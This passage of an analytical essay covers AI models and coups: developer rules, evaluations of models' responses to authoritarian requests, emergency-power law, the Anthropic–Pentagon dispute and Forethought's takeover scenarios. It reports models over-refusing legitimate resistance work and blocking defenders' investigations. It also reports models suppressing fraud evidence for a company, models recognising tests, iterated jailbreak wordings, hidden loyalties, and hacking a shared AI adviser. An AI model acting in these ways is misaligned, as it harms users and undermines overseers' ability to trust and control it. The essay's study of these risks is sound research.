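The variations on Milgram's obedience experiment are more useful here than his best-known result. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, only four of the 40 real volunteers continued to the end. This fits the coordination model of coups. Pollsters question each soldier alone, which removes the influence of colleagues, and that influence may matter most.

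Survey respondents also face none of the rewards and penalties in the decision rule for officers and officials, so they can say "I would refuse" without risk and sound honourable. That probably inflates the share who say they would refuse. Surveys could err in the other direction too. A soldier who expects to obey may change his mind when he is facing a crowd and the rest of his unit is hesitating. The troops in Seoul might not have predicted how slowly they would act.

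Publishing a survey can itself affect whether people obey. An officer who reads that four in five of his colleagues recognise a duty to refuse has some reason to expect that others would refuse too. The figure might therefore be more useful for encouraging refusal than for predicting it.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude flatly forbids help with the most flagrant seizures of power and leaves less clear cases to Claude's judgement. Claude has to make those judgements with little information, because it typically cannot verify who is writing or why. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million would use them to harm others. Anthropic also reassures Claude that it is not the last line of defence,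 since the company and its business customers can have their own safeguards.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI pledges not to allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes", or for large-scale manipulation or exclusion. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company says it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative.

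OpenAI's approach makes a model more predictable and avoids the question of who authorised a piece of software to overrule a government, but it depends on whoever controls the top of the chain of command. Anthropic's approach depends less on the company and more on the quality of the model's judgement. But *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, finds it extremely unclear how Claude should act when the people in charge of it are illegitimate. Its example is a copy of Claude running on weights stolen by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. A president who took over a developer during a self-coup would raise the same difficulty, and the case would be more complicated because some courts might recognise his claim.

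### Tests of models with authoritarian requests

Published tests of these rules only began to appear in 2026. In March, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the practices of past authoritarians, such as tracking down dissidents or weakening the courts under cover of reform. The scenarios ranged from blunt requests to routine-looking tasks whose purpose was clear only from the surrounding material. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5, and scores of 4 or higher counted as resistance.

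Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every blunt request, but all five models complied with almost every request that looked routine. Hall describes a few exceptions. In one, Claude refused to improve software meant to target dissidents, and in others, a model voiced concern but did the work anyway.

Later results come from Hall's July 2026 leaderboard, which covered 20 models and used 103 scenarios he had kept private. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reproduces the scores. The scores call for some caution because the article gives Llama 4 Maverick a perfect record on direct requests and a total score of zero, which cannot both be right.

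| Developer | Blunt requests resisted, March 2026 | All requests resisted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All (Claude Opus 4.6) | 91.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | All (GPT-5.4) | 85.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | Most (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 53.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | Half (Grok 4) | 66% (Grok 4.5) |
| DeepSeek | Just over a fifth (DeepSeek V3.2) | 11.7% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The two columns use different scenarios, so they do not measure change over time. They show that whether a model goes along depends heavily on its developer, so someone who wants help with repression and gets a refusal from Claude can try DeepSeek.

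Anthropic has since added a similar measure to its testing. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes about 2,600 sessions in which another AI model probed Claude for many kinds of bad behaviour, including willingness to help plan a coup or a self-coup. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was much less open to misuse in general than earlier comparable models, but that it still occasionally helped with extreme requests, such as developing weapons, even when the requester used no elaborate trickery.

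Good scores may not carry over to a real crisis, for two reasons. First, Hall wrote in *Free Systems trains Claude directly* that Anthropic uses his test to train its models as well as to evaluate them, whereas the system card says only that his test inspired the measure. If he is right, a high score may partly reflect practice on similar questions, which is why he wants new scenarios kept secret. Second, models can often tell a test from real use. Opus 4.8 consistently rated records of real work as more realistic than test records. Somewhat reassuringly, its behaviour changed only moderately when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

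*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found lower refusal rates. It tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests about gaining or removing power. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5 per cent of requests to weaken someone else, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone. For the last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the loser was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a whole society.

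The models went along with more than half of the requests to take power from a society, but the requests specified no means, and some described ordinary contests that it is usually right to help with, such as winning a promotion over the person above. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and models that think before answering might respond differently. The rise with the number of people affected is more informative than any single rate, because it did not appear in control requests that shifted no power.

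### Pressure from the people in charge

Hall tested the models without a system prompt, the standing instructions a business or government customer gives a model before any user writes to it. A government that had bought a model would write one. *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian attitudes, found that a simple authoritarian system prompt greatly strengthened them in 15 of 17 models. The test measured the attitudes models expressed, not what they agreed to do, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they would refuse.

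Rivasseau and Fung (2026) tested conduct more directly in *I must delete the evidence*. They put 16 models in the role of an AI agent working for a company, and a majority chose to suppress evidence of fraud and harm to protect the company's profits, though some resisted well. *Open source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks*, which adapts Milgram's procedure for AI models, argues that testing a model with a single request may be misleading because its behaviour can deteriorate under sustained pressure. Anyone planning a takeover would have plenty of time to apply that pressure.

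Like soldiers, AI models refuse most reliably when the violation is flagrant. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites tests in which most models refused more than 90 per cent of requests that broke humanitarian law, and the best refused over 98 per cent, but it still calls these refusals fragile. No comparable tests exist for an emergency decree of doubtful legality.

### Refusals that help the wrong side

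A high refusal rate is not necessarily good, because people resisting a takeover need help too. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the time. In more than half of cases they discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience, but this seemed to make little difference to whether they helped. They might well have refused a South Korean legislator who asked how to get past the police on the night of 3 December 2024.

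Political censorship can have the same effect. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared ten models and found that Chinese ones refused otherwise identical political requests more often when the requests concerned China than when they concerned a foreign or fictional country. These models most resisted helping people to organise, even peacefully and in support of the government. Lee Jae-myung was organising people when he asked the public to come to the Assembly. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that applications built on many major models could inadvertently spread speech restrictions that reflect particular governments' efforts to stifle criticism. An application could then refuse to help a citizen criticise her government even where the law protects her right to do so.

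Safeguards on AI models have already hindered defenders in an emergency. Live in the Future recounts that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack on its systems in July 2026, the safeguards on commercial models blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran a Chinese model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. The article concludes that models that resist dictators are less useful in general, but Hall's scenarios can't support that because they test authoritarian requests and leave out ordinary work.

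### What a better test would measure

A good test would pair a lawful order with an unlawful one that looks almost the same. In one version, the tester might ask a model that controls a building's gates to enforce a properly approved curfew. In the other, the tester might ask it to keep legislators out under an unconstitutional proclamation. The model should obey the first order and refuse the second, and the tester should count both refusals of the lawful order and compliance with the unlawful one as mistakes.

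Wrong refusals matter because most emergency orders are lawful. Bjørnskov and colleagues found that about 13 per cent of declared emergencies were unlawful. If the same share of orders were unlawful, a model that refused 90 per cent of unlawful orders and 10 per cent of lawful ones would correctly refuse 11.7 of every 100 orders and wrongly refuse 8.7. More than four in ten of its refusals would be mistakes, and a government would have a strong argument for disabling the model's ability to refuse.

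The test should also give the model tools, a system prompt written by the supposed government, and documents that might be forged, and let the task run for hours. It should include the versions that developers sell to armies and ministries, which may follow different rules from the public ones. It should repeat each scenario many times in different words. Hall used a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer, and Martorell and colleagues sent each request to each model once, so neither study shows how often the same model would answer the same request differently.

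### A hundred officers and a hundred copies

People differ in courage, politics and how much they have to lose, so some will usually refuse to join a plot that needs many of them. But copies of one AI model share the same weights and tend to respond alike to the same instructions. Anthropic makes a related point when it describes Claude's decisions as "more like policies than individual choices".

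Suppose a takeover needs the holders of at least 60 of 100 posts to go along. The table compares 100 people who decide independently with 100 copies of an AI model that all decide the same way.

| Chance that any one goes along | Takeover succeeds with independent people | Takeover succeeds with identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Less than 0.01% | 40% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 60% |
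| 70% | 99% | 70% |

If most people would refuse, replacing them with copies of one AI model that are no more obedient gives a hopeless plot a reasonable chance of success. But if each person has a 70 per cent chance of going along, copies are safer, because there is a 30 per cent chance that they all refuse. An average refusal rate alone would not show this difference.

Both columns describe extremes. Soldiers watch each other, so they are far from independent, as the coordination model shows. Copies of a model may receive different documents or instructions, and their answers usually vary somewhat at random. But soldiers act together because of what they learn about one another, and a vote or a broadcast can change what they do within minutes. Copies act alike because of how the developer trained them, so news of a vote affects them only if somebody gives it to them and their training leads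 them to take it into account.

Plotters can also rehearse with a model. Proposing treason to 300 officers is dangerous because any of them may report it, but someone with private access to a model can test 300 wordings of the proposal on it in an afternoon. If each wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 95 per cent (1 − 0.99^300). The successful wording would then probably work on other copies of the model.

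A model's refusal also lasts only as long as the model stays in use. Hall accepts that the head of an AI developer, or a sufficiently powerful official, will always be able to get round a model's guardrails. Fujimori needed months to get reliable officers into place, but a government that controlled a developer's computers could replace a model that refuses with one that complies, in every post at once.

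## Emergency clauses that can override AI rules, and how they have been used

If a government wanted to replace an AI model that refused its requests with one that complied, it would have good reason to do so lawfully, because officials and companies cooperate more readily with an order that looks valid. American law gives presidents many emergency powers, and some AI laws have their own exceptions for national security or urgent cases.

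### The National Emergencies Act

In 1976, four old emergencies were still in force in the United States, one dating from 1933, so Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to bring such declarations under control. The act does not define an emergency. A president signs a proclamation, names the statutes he wants to use and informs Congress, which gives him access to powers that more than 120 other statutes reserve for emergencies. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, which takes only a short notice. For more than 45 years, presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

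The act originally let the two chambers of Congress end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. The Supreme Court removed this check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. The House of Representatives had voted on its own to overrule the government's decision to let Jagdish Chadha, whose student visa had expired, stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, explains that Congress then rewrote the emergencies act to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

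Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If everyone votes, a president can therefore keep an emergency going with the support of 34 of 100 senators. Under Ackerman's escalator, but not under current law, he would eventually need the support of 80 per cent of the legislature. In early 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to build his border wall. Under the original act, the Senate's vote would have ended the emergency. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him.

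The act also gives Congress duties that it can neglect. The text on GovInfo, the government's legal database, requires each chamber to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress mostly failed to do so for four decades. The compiled text in GovInfo's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) also gives a committee 15 calendar days to report a resolution that the other chamber has passed, and the full chamber three more days to vote, unless it decides otherwise. In March 2025 the House suspended these deadlines by adopting a rule that no day in the rest of that year's session counted as a calendar day for ending the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada.

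In *National Emergencies Act*, a guide for congressional staff, Greene (2025) counted 16 resolutions to end an emergency. One had become law, a resolution signed by President Biden that ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023. A draft bill from the Office of Rep. Roy (2026) would reverse the default by requiring Congress to approve any renewal of an emergency.

### Powers over trade, industry and communications

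Three statutes matter most for AI, and only one of them always depends on an emergency declared under the 1976 act.

| Statute | Trigger | Power | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 1977 | Declared emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in which a foreigner has an interest | As long as the emergency | Courts, or a joint resolution |
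| Defense Production Act, 1950 | A finding that the order promotes national defence | Make companies put government orders first, and demand information | Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it | Courts |
| Communications Act, section 706, 1934 | Proclaimed emergency for radio; war or threat of war for wires | Close networks or take them over | For wires, up to six months after the threat ends | Courts; owners can claim compensation |

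IEEPA is aimed at foreign threats, but it also reaches American AI developers, because they have foreign investors and customers and use chips made abroad. For example, a president could use it to stop a developer from renting computing power to foreigners. The act exempts "informational materials", and judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. It is unclear whether a model's weights would qualify.

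The Defense Production Act does not require a declared emergency, and its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. In October 2023 Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make developers report to the government on safety tests of their largest models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Emergency law can therefore create an AI rule as well as override one, but a later president can revoke a rule that rests on an executive order.

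It is harder to say whether the act could force a developer to remove a model's safeguards. Government regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. A developer could argue that it does not supply a version of its model without safeguards. But the act shields a company from damages and penalties for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In the decision rule for officers and officials, *P* is the loss from going along with something that later fails, and this protection could bring it close to zero.

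Section 706 was written for telegraphs and radio stations, though "wires" plausibly includes the cables that carry the internet. Its text still lets Congress end a president's control of wires early by concurrent resolution, but that check is probably invalid after *Chadha*. The section could matter even if nobody used it against an AI developer. If the president had lawfully closed the networks in Seoul in 2024, he could have stopped legislators from summoning each other and the public.

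The three statutes let a president give orders that conflict with AI safety laws, and leave courts to decide whether a company must obey the order or the law. None of the statutes lets a president suspend AI safety laws in general.

### Exceptions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of whether a government or a private contractor runs them. According to the Act's preamble, a military system becomes subject to the rules if someone uses it for ordinary policing, even temporarily. The exclusion covers AI systems, but frontier developers' duties apply to models, so a company that sells one model to both an army and the public would probably still have those duties.

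The narrower exceptions allow officials to act first and ask permission afterwards.

| Article | What it allows | Check | When it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(3) | Military and national security systems escape the Act | None in the Act itself | Since 2 February 2025 |
| 5(3) | In urgent cases, police start live facial recognition in public without prior authorisation | Request to a judge or independent authority within 24 hours; if refused, police stop and delete the data | Since 2 February 2025, where national law permits such use |
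| 26(10) | Police run facial recognition on recorded footage without prior authorisation | Request within 48 hours | From 2 December 2027 |
| 46 | A high-risk system goes into use before its conformity assessment | Commission and other member states have 15 days to object | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates are later than in the original Act because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Until those duties apply, police forces do not have to carry out the assessment, so they need no emergency exemption from it.

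The exception for live facial recognition is the best designed of the four, because it sets a deadline in hours and gives the decision to someone outside the police. It would still fail if the police ignored a refusal, but they could not claim that the time limit was unclear.

None of these articles would let a government suspend the whole Act in a crisis. The EU's treaties might give a government some latitude, because they leave national security to the member states and allow for measures a state takes in a war or during serious internal disturbances. If the Commission thinks a state is abusing these provisions, it can go directly to the EU's Court of Justice, which would hear the case in private. The Commission has also been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and could make a developer restrict or recall a dangerous one. But this power covers models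 on the market and does not clearly extend to stopping a training run.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The two American state laws on frontier AI rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
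| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Power to block a training run | None | None |

New York's legislature originally voted to ban developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

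SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that helped the Pentagon build a dangerous system might therefore have less to disclose than one that built the same system for a bank.

Governors can also override these laws in an emergency. California's governor can suspend a regulatory statute during a state of emergency if he decides that complying with it would hinder the response. New York's governor has a similar power, for 30 days at a time. For instance, a governor might suspend a requirement to report incidents because a developer's engineers were busy helping to restore a power grid. In both states, the legislature can end the emergency powers by a concurrent resolution, which the governor can't veto. Congress lost this check in *Chadha*, but the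 two legislatures kept it because that ruling interpreted the federal constitution.

### Who could unblock a dangerous training run

Suppose Congress went further than either state and created an AI safety office inside the Commerce Department. Its director may halt a training run if tests suggest the model could help people make biological weapons. She halts a 90-day run at a large developer. The president believes a rival country is about to overtake the United States and wants the run to go ahead.

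| Step | Who acts | What it takes | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt the run | President or defence secretary | A military contract, if the law exempts defence projects | A duty to tell Congress |
| Waive the rule | Commerce secretary, if the law lets him overrule the director | One signature | A lawsuit, if anyone is entitled to bring one |
| Dismiss the director | President | One letter | Legal protection against dismissal |
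| Defund the office | Congress, or budget officials who hold back money | A vote, or a delay of some weeks | Laws against withholding money |
| Ignore a court | Officials and the developer | Their willingness to disobey | Fines, prosecution or resignations |

The first two steps could be lawful, and they might be the hardest to challenge. A developer can sue if the director blocks its run, because it is losing money, but if the president unblocks a run, the risk falls on the general public. American courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete and imminent injury to themselves, and a biological attack that might happen in two years probably does not count.

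Protecting the director from dismissal would help less than it seems to. In 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump's removals of several officials with such protection take effect while their lawsuits continued. A dismissed director's temporary replacement could withdraw the order on the first day, and if she won her job back a year later, she couldn't reverse a run that took 90 days.

Congress controls the office's budget, but the executive can also gain some control through timing. In late August 2025, with the financial year due to end on 30 September, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid and withheld the money while Congress considered the request. A judge ordered the government to spend about $4 billion of it, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold. A small safety office could lose its inspectors in much less time than this dispute took.

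Defying a court is the only step that always breaks the law, and it needs the most people. The marshals who carry out federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The president can also pardon officials for criminal contempt. A judge can still impose daily fines on the developer, however. An order under the Defense Production Act might protect the developer from those fines, but nobody has tested this.

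The president may therefore get his way without declaring an emergency or breaking the law. He could also use the same office against a developer he dislikes, by telling the director to find that its next training run is dangerous. Making the director harder to overrule would help with both problems, but then nobody could correct her if she were wrong.

### Tariffs under emergency economic powers

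*Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and claimed that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) let him impose tariffs in response. No president had used the act for tariffs before. The government argued that the act allows the president to regulate imports, that tariffs are a traditional way to do so, and that judges should be slow to second-guess a president on foreign affairs. The importers who sued replied that the act never mentions tariffs.

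On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the importers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the opinion distinguished the power to "regulate" imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

The ruling came nearly nine months after a trade court found the tariffs unlawful in May 2025, and they stayed in force during the appeals. According to *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, a tracker run by the business leaders' group Leadership Now Project, the government had collected more than $130 billion under the tariffs. Trump ended them after the ruling and replaced them within hours under a trade law that caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

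The law restrained the president here, since he gave up an unlimited power for a limited one. But the Court decided only what IEEPA allows in an emergency, not whether trade deficits, which the United States had run for decades, were an emergency. A president who declared an emergency over AI could expect judges to examine his measures more closely than his reasons. He would also have a stronger legal case than Trump had if he blocked chip imports, because IEEPA expressly lets a president prohibit imports.

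### Troops in American cities

In June 2025 Trump took control of about 4,000 members of California's National Guard and sent them to Los Angeles, along with 700 Marines, after protests against immigration raids. He later ordered Guard troops to Portland and Chicago. He relied on a statute that lets the president take control of the Guard during a rebellion, or when he cannot enforce the law with "the regular forces". The government argued that protesters were stopping immigration officers from doing their jobs, and that courts should not review the president's judgement. The states answered that their police were coping and that Trump was exaggerating the disorder to take control of troops who normally answer to governors.

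Judges disagreed at first. An appeals court let the Los Angeles deployment continue, while judges in Oregon and Illinois blocked the other two within days. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead. It read "the regular forces" as probably meaning the professional military, so the president could invoke the statute only where he could lawfully use soldiers to enforce the law. About a week later Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from all three cities.

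Trump still had a stronger power available in the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use soldiers to enforce the law without a governor's consent. The act gives Congress no vote and sets no time limit. He threatened to invoke it in January 2026 over protests in Minneapolis.

A short time limit can end the use of an emergency power, as one did in Washington, D.C., in 2025. That August, Trump declared a crime emergency and took control of the city's police under a law that allows this for 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress did not extend it, and his control ended in September. The National Guard troops he had sent at the same time stayed, because he had deployed them under a different power with no such limit.

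### What the Pentagon threatened and what it did

The most direct test of AI rules so far took place without a declared emergency. It was a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, described in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on its Claude models and let the military use them "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

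Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If he did not, the department would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the department was treating Anthropic as both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without. The judge later held that inconsistency against the government. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

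| Measure | Date in 2026 | Threatened or used | What courts decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act order | 24 February | Threatened | No ruling |
| Civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the phase-out | 27 February | Threatened | No ruling |
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | 27 February | Used | Unlawful retaliation (California) |
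| Ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic | 27 February | Used | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under a procurement law known as section 3252 | 3 March | Used | Unlawful (California) |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | 3 March | Used | Upheld (Washington) |

Trump and Hegseth announced the two measures of 27 February on social media. Agencies began to comply the same day, and State Department staff received a message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Nobody in the record first asked whether the president had the authority to give this order. Like many of the officials in Turkey and Germany, agency staff had an instruction from a lawful superior to do what looked like routine administration.

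### The arguments for and against the designation

The government's strongest argument is about who decides how a democracy fights. Hegseth said that this decision belonged to the president and the voters, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. The department also doubted that it could rely on the company, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes one reason. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software. He also reported that Anthropic had proposed that the department phone it in real time for permission to exceed a limit.

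Anthropic replied that it had no means of interfering. Its restrictions were purely contractual, and once the department had installed a model, the company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The version of Claude for national security users recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them. Amodei wrote that the restrictions reflected how unreliable the models still were, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the court the department could simply stop buying Claude without labelling Anthropic a danger.

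Forethought argues that a leader cannot unilaterally remove terms that the technology itself enforces. The technology did not enforce Anthropic's two limits. They were a promise that the military could have broken without the company knowing. The department still demanded their removal, which suggests that the promise mattered to it, perhaps because officers and contractors would have felt bound by it.

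### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the section 3252 designation and both orders of 27 February. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She noted that the government had changed its argument, first warning that the company could switch Claude off during an operation and then, once that proved impossible, that a future update might be poisoned. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its only remaining ground was distrust, which Lin attributed largely to Anthropic's public criticism. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract.

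Lin also found that the department had skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment himself. It was four pages long and came three days after Hegseth announced the result. Lin still left the department free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

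The 2018 law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the law does not require bad motives, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves and that the military cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, whereas Lin had found that the government was punishing its speech.

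Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" in the same definition and concluded that it means deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats.

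Katsas's point about new versions describes the technology fairly, but it applies equally to every company that trains models. On his reading, the law could also cover law-following AI. A developer that trains a model to refuse unlawful orders is deliberately making it withhold a function, and if the model refuses an order the department thinks is lawful, the developer's good intentions would be no defence. The court did not decide such a case, and an agency that asked for a law-following model would have little reason to complain, though a later secretary might not want the model an earlier one had bought.

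The designation also makes it costlier for other developers to refuse. Anthropic told the California court that if the measures at issue there took effect, it would lose half or more of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. In the decision rule, this is *Q*, the loss from refusing when the government prevails, and a company with fewer other customers might not survive it.

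### Where the dispute stands

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March 2026. The California court blocked the measures challenged there 17 days later, and the government appealed. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation while it heard the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

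Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The D.C. Circuit's judgment followed on 25 September. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

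For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business with contractors and with most of the agencies that had cut it off. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. If Anthropic had sued to stop a 90-day training run on the day it began, an order as quick as Lin's first would have come in the third week, and a judgment as slow as the D.C. Circuit's would have come 110 days after the run ended.

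## Scenario studies of how AI could change the chances of a takeover

When the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude, it asked only for lawful uses, but a leader planning a takeover would also want AI that carried out unlawful orders. In a 2025 Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined what such a leader could do. They assumed AI that, unlike the models of 2025, beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. By late 2026 AI agents had broken into companies' systems, but no army had robots that could do a soldier's whole job.

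### Replacing accomplices with AI

Forethought warns that a ruler could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders with AI systems that obey him alone. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could ask for military AI that follows his orders without arousing suspicion. It is also hard to specify in advance what such a system should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In a war or a pandemic, a government might use emergency powers to deploy AI with little review. Once in power, the ruler could also replace his accomplices with AI, so that none of them could push him aside as Nasser did Naguib.

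An AI system could also appear to serve its owner while secretly working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading developer would be best placed to arrange this, and that AI systems with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to systems they helped to build. Researchers have already made models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. But in 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was easy to discover and would be very hard to build into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. It expects methods for hiding and detecting these loyalties to improve, but doesn't claim to know which will improve faster.

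Finally, a few people might have AI far better than anyone else's. Forethought roughly estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company might be able to run between a million and ten billion AI workers. This range comes from dividing the 10^23 calculations a second the company might be able to perform by estimates for a human brain, which run from 10^13 to 10^17. It assumes that AI would use computing power as efficiently as a brain.

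Forethought expects the number of frontier developers to shrink because training costs keep rising, a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away from its rivals, and a government might merge developers into a single project for security. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

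Access to unreleased models could also narrow inside each developer. Many employees use them because their research requires it, but fewer would need to if AI did the research. AI already does some of it. Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. It also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, so an executive who wanted to misuse it would have to evade or remove them.

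### Routes through the army and through politics

Forethought describes four routes to a takeover that use military AI. A leader could command AI forces that answer only to him. Someone outside the chain of command could control AI forces through a hidden loyalty. A group with far better hacking abilities than anyone else could disable some systems and take over others. Or a company or an official could secretly build a robot army. Only this last route would work if the national army had not already adopted autonomous weapons.

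AI could also help with more familiar kinds of takeover. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack into it and have it tell them that the army already supports the coup. The coordination model of coups suggests that this would work only if each officer knew that his colleagues were getting the same advice, a condition the scenario leaves out.

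In another scenario, a head of state uses AI to plan his campaigns, watch the population and prosecute selected opponents. He then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and invokes emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, few people can stop him. Much of this resembles events in Turkey, though the government there could cite a real coup attempt.

These routes mix steps that have happened before with steps that nobody has tried.

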